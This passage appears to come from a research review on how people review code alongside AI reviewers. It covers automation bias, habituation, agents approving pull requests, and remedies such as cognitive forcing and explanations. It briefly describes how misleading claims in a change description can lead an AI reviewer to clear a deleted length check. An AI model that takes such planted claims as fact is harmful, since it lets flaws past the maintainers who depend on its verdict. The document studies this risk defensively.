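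Errors can also coincide because the person searches less after seeing the AI's verdict. No study has measured this for security reviews, but there is some evidence on how people's habits change as they review AI-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviewing periods to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of the reviews.

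Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers wrote less as they approved more. But reviewers would also write less if the code had improved, because they would have less to object to, and the study did not measure code quality. Reviewers probably did not become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period.

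*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports a trend in the opposite direction. In its sample, the share of AI-written pull requests merged without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human-written rate of about 14% by early 2026. Both trends could be real if more changes get a human review but each review becomes more cursory.

Reviewers may also lose the ability to check the AI's verdict. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's 1983 argument that as a system automates more of the work, its operators get less practice and are less prepared to step in when it fails.

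### Interactive assistants and autonomous agents

A maintainer who tells an interactive assistant that a change looks fine can also sway its verdict, so its agreement is then weak evidence that the code is sound. The second opinion is more useful if she doesn't reveal her own view, and easier to check if she asks a specific question, such as which callers of `read_name` limit the length and on which lines.

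If an autonomous agent cannot approve changes and somebody else really reviews them, the project is in one of the last two rows of the table. *3100 Opinions* cites research in which the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of AI-written pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. That developer has already decided that the change is worth submitting, so their review is hardly an independent check.

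If the agent can approve changes, the project is in the second row. Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports fully automatic review only for narrow changes with minor consequences, and that an accountable person should make the final decision on the rest. Agents did up to 25.5% worse on two large private code repositories, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project to find.

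Across six leading models, the agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but diagnosed the bug correctly in only 56.2%. They rarely ran the code. In one task from Selenium, a browser-testing project, every model endorsed a faulty condition because the description and a code comment both stated what the code was supposed to do. Nothing suggests that the author meant to mislead anyone, so an honest mistake in a description can have the same effect as an attack.

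Minor changes are hard to identify. Yang and colleagues found that agents miss more bugs in large and mixed changes, and suggest cheaper review for small, uniform ones. That is sensible for ordinary bugs, but the change to `read_name` could also pass as minor, because it deletes only two lines and has a harmless title. The odds that an agent catches a bug are also about 2.6 times as high when the bug is visible in the diff, and the decisive evidence about `read_name` is in its callers. A project that lets an agent approve minor changes should therefore define them by what the code does, and exclude anything that handles untrusted input or permissions, however small the diff.

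Some practitioners already recommend rules of this kind. *3100 Opinions* quotes sources who would require human sign-off on code that affects security or authentication and let automated checks approve routine changes. The study uses blog posts and Reddit threads to build a theory of how AI affects code review, presented as a set of claims to test. According to the theory, this tiered policy shortens the wait for review, while requiring human approval for every change lengthens it. A heavier load makes reviewers read less deeply, so a universal rule could also weaken the reviews that matter most.

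Practitioners disagree about whether automated review makes code more secure. One source credits CodeRabbit with catching about 82% of planted bugs, while another says that automated review catches style issues but misses race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of events). The collection includes vendors' marketing and the opinions of keen early adopters, so it is better evidence of what people believe than of how well the tools work.

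### Remedies borrowed from other fields

No known experiment shows that any remedy helps code reviewers catch a security flaw after an AI has wrongly cleared the code. Explicitly asking reviewers to look for security flaws greatly improved detection in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, but they had no AI. The evidence for making people think before they accept an AI's advice comes from other tasks.

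Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates to replace. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the results were:

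| | Followed the wrong suggestion | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy that participants lost when the AI's advice was wrong. But across all the meals, participants picked the right ingredient about equally often with forcing (57%) and without it (56%), and both groups did better than people without AI (42%). Forcing must therefore have reduced accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right. This trade could be worthwhile in security review, where missing a vulnerability usually does more harm than questioning a correct verdict.

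The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so there is no evidence here that deciding first works better than a short delay. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. Across the experiment, people who liked an interface more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, which is a reason not to choose a review tool by how much developers like it.

Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forms of it failed to reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found forcing can make automation bias worse.

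Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers do their own code review before seeing the AI's, although they didn't test this approach. Its main advantage is that the reviewer searches the whole change before the AI's comments can direct her attention. The comments can still change her mind later. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 participants recorded their judgement of each medical image before seeing an AI's output. On the 27 clear-cut images, the output led them to correct 61 wrong answers and abandon 40 right ones.

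Time pressure may make this worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, put the frequency of automation bias at about 7%. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent but seemed to make the errors more severe.

Agreement with the AI can also mislead a reviewer when both make the same mistake. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendation more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own judgement. A maintainer who has overlooked the missing length check may likewise treat the AI's clean verdict as confirmation and merge with more confidence. Reviewing first does not help catch flaws that both miss. In Liu and Gao's tests, committing first also did little to stop a model from accepting false assurances.

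**Making it easier to disagree** has some support from a much larger experiment, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had actually written the figures and planted the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them.

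People who had to supply the right figure accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work thus made people less willing to object, without clearly changing their accuracy.

Code review already has this imbalance. A maintainer can approve a change with one click, but to object she has to explain the problem and perhaps argue with the author. Requiring a written reason for overruling the AI makes agreement even easier by comparison. Before she accepts a clean verdict, the project could instead ask her to write a sentence on what she checked. This suggestion follows from the experiment's logic, but nobody has tested it on code reviewers.

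The other measures that Beck and colleagues tried had no clear effect. A bonus for the most accurate participants didn't help, and people did about equally well whether the first three figures they saw were all correct or all wrong. People who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that warning people to be sceptical would make them more accurate.

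The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. A false claim that every caller checks the length is like the second kind, because the maintainer has to understand what each caller's check covers to catch it.

### Remedies tried in code review

Experiments with code reviewers have tested two other ideas, both on code in general. The first is to provide **AI on request** instead of upfront. For *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, ten employees of WirelessCar, a Swedish company, each reviewed two pull requests. In one review, the assistant began with a summary and a list of possible problems, and in the other it only answered the reviewer's questions.

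Participants generally preferred to have the AI's review upfront, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask for it when they knew the code well or wanted to keep control. One participant worried about getting "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. The experiment didn't measure how many faults participants found, so it can't show which approach is safer.

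Reviewers most wanted the AI to go first on code they didn't know, which is awkward for security because that is where they are least able to notice its mistakes. But an assistant that waits for questions may not help with flaws the reviewer never thought to ask about.

One participant suggested that the AI summarise the change, then the reviewer look for problems and ask the AI whether there are any more. This keeps most of the benefit of reviewing first, but the summary can still mislead her. The assistant at WirelessCar could read the author's description as well as the diff, so it could have repeated a false claim about the callers as fact. Redaction would help if the project also applied it to the summary.

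A project could also collapse the AI's verdict by default, as Meta did with AI-written patches in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*. Collapsing the patches removed the delay they had caused, but the trial measured time and did not measure missed flaws.

The second idea is to add **explanations**. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, had 34 people accept or reject nine small changes to Python programs. GPT-4o recommended a decision on each change, with varying amounts of explanation:

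| What the reviewer saw | Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| The same, with detailed explanations linked to the code | 3.99 | 77% |

The AI's recommendation always matched what the project had actually decided, so agreement with it also measures accuracy. Giving reasons improved accuracy significantly. The detailed explanations seem to have reduced it again, but that difference could be due to chance. Also, an error in the software that assigned the tasks gave the groups slightly different mixes of changes.

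Gao and colleagues suggest that detail gives people more to question. All the answers in which participants doubted the AI's reasoning came from the group that received the most explanation. Such doubts would be valuable if the AI were wrong, but the experiment didn't test that case. It did show that people trusted the same recommendations more when they came with more text. An AI reviewer misled by an attacker's claims can also produce fluent reasons for them.

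Research in other fields suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI only when checking its answer takes less effort than doing the task alone. *AI Watchdog* reports this result from five studies with 731 participants. An explanation of a reported flaw often meets this condition, because the reviewer can go to the line and see whether a security check is missing. An explanation of why there is no flaw usually doesn't, because the reviewer would have to repeat the search to confirm it.

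An AI reviewer could make a clean verdict easier to check by listing every caller it opened and the line in each that limits the length. The maintainer could then look at those lines and search for callers missing from the list. A general statement that the input is validated elsewhere saves her no work and may give her a false sense of understanding. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that programmers who misunderstand unfamiliar code usually find out because they can't complete their task, whereas a reviewer can approve a change without ever discovering the misunderstanding.

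### The case for reading the AI's review first

The best argument for AI-first review is that human reviewers miss many bugs. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the best agent found most of the bugs that had already got past human reviewers. A maintainer who accepted all of its correct findings and looked for nothing herself would have caught far more bugs than people did on their own. This comparison overstates the agent's benefit, because she would have to pick out the correct finding from about six per change. Even so, relying heavily on a strong agent can improve review for ordinary bugs.

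The benefit is probably greatest for people who would otherwise hardly review the code. A security engineer at WirelessCar expected the biggest effect on developers who "usually just skim through" and approve. Telling such a reviewer to examine the code before opening the AI's comments may achieve nothing, because she can skim it, write that she found no problems and then read the AI's review. An upfront list at least gives her something specific to look at.

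Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers did relatively better on problems that make code hard to maintain, while agents did relatively better on severe bugs and reliability. A maintainer who has twenty minutes to review a large change may therefore do best to start with the agent's findings.

This argument is much weaker for changes whose author might be trying to deceive the reviewer, because the agent's advantage can disappear and her own search becomes the main protection. Searching first can add little work if she limits the search to the security question. For `read_name`, she would open the callers and check whether each one limits the name's length before reading the description's explanation or the AI's verdict on it.
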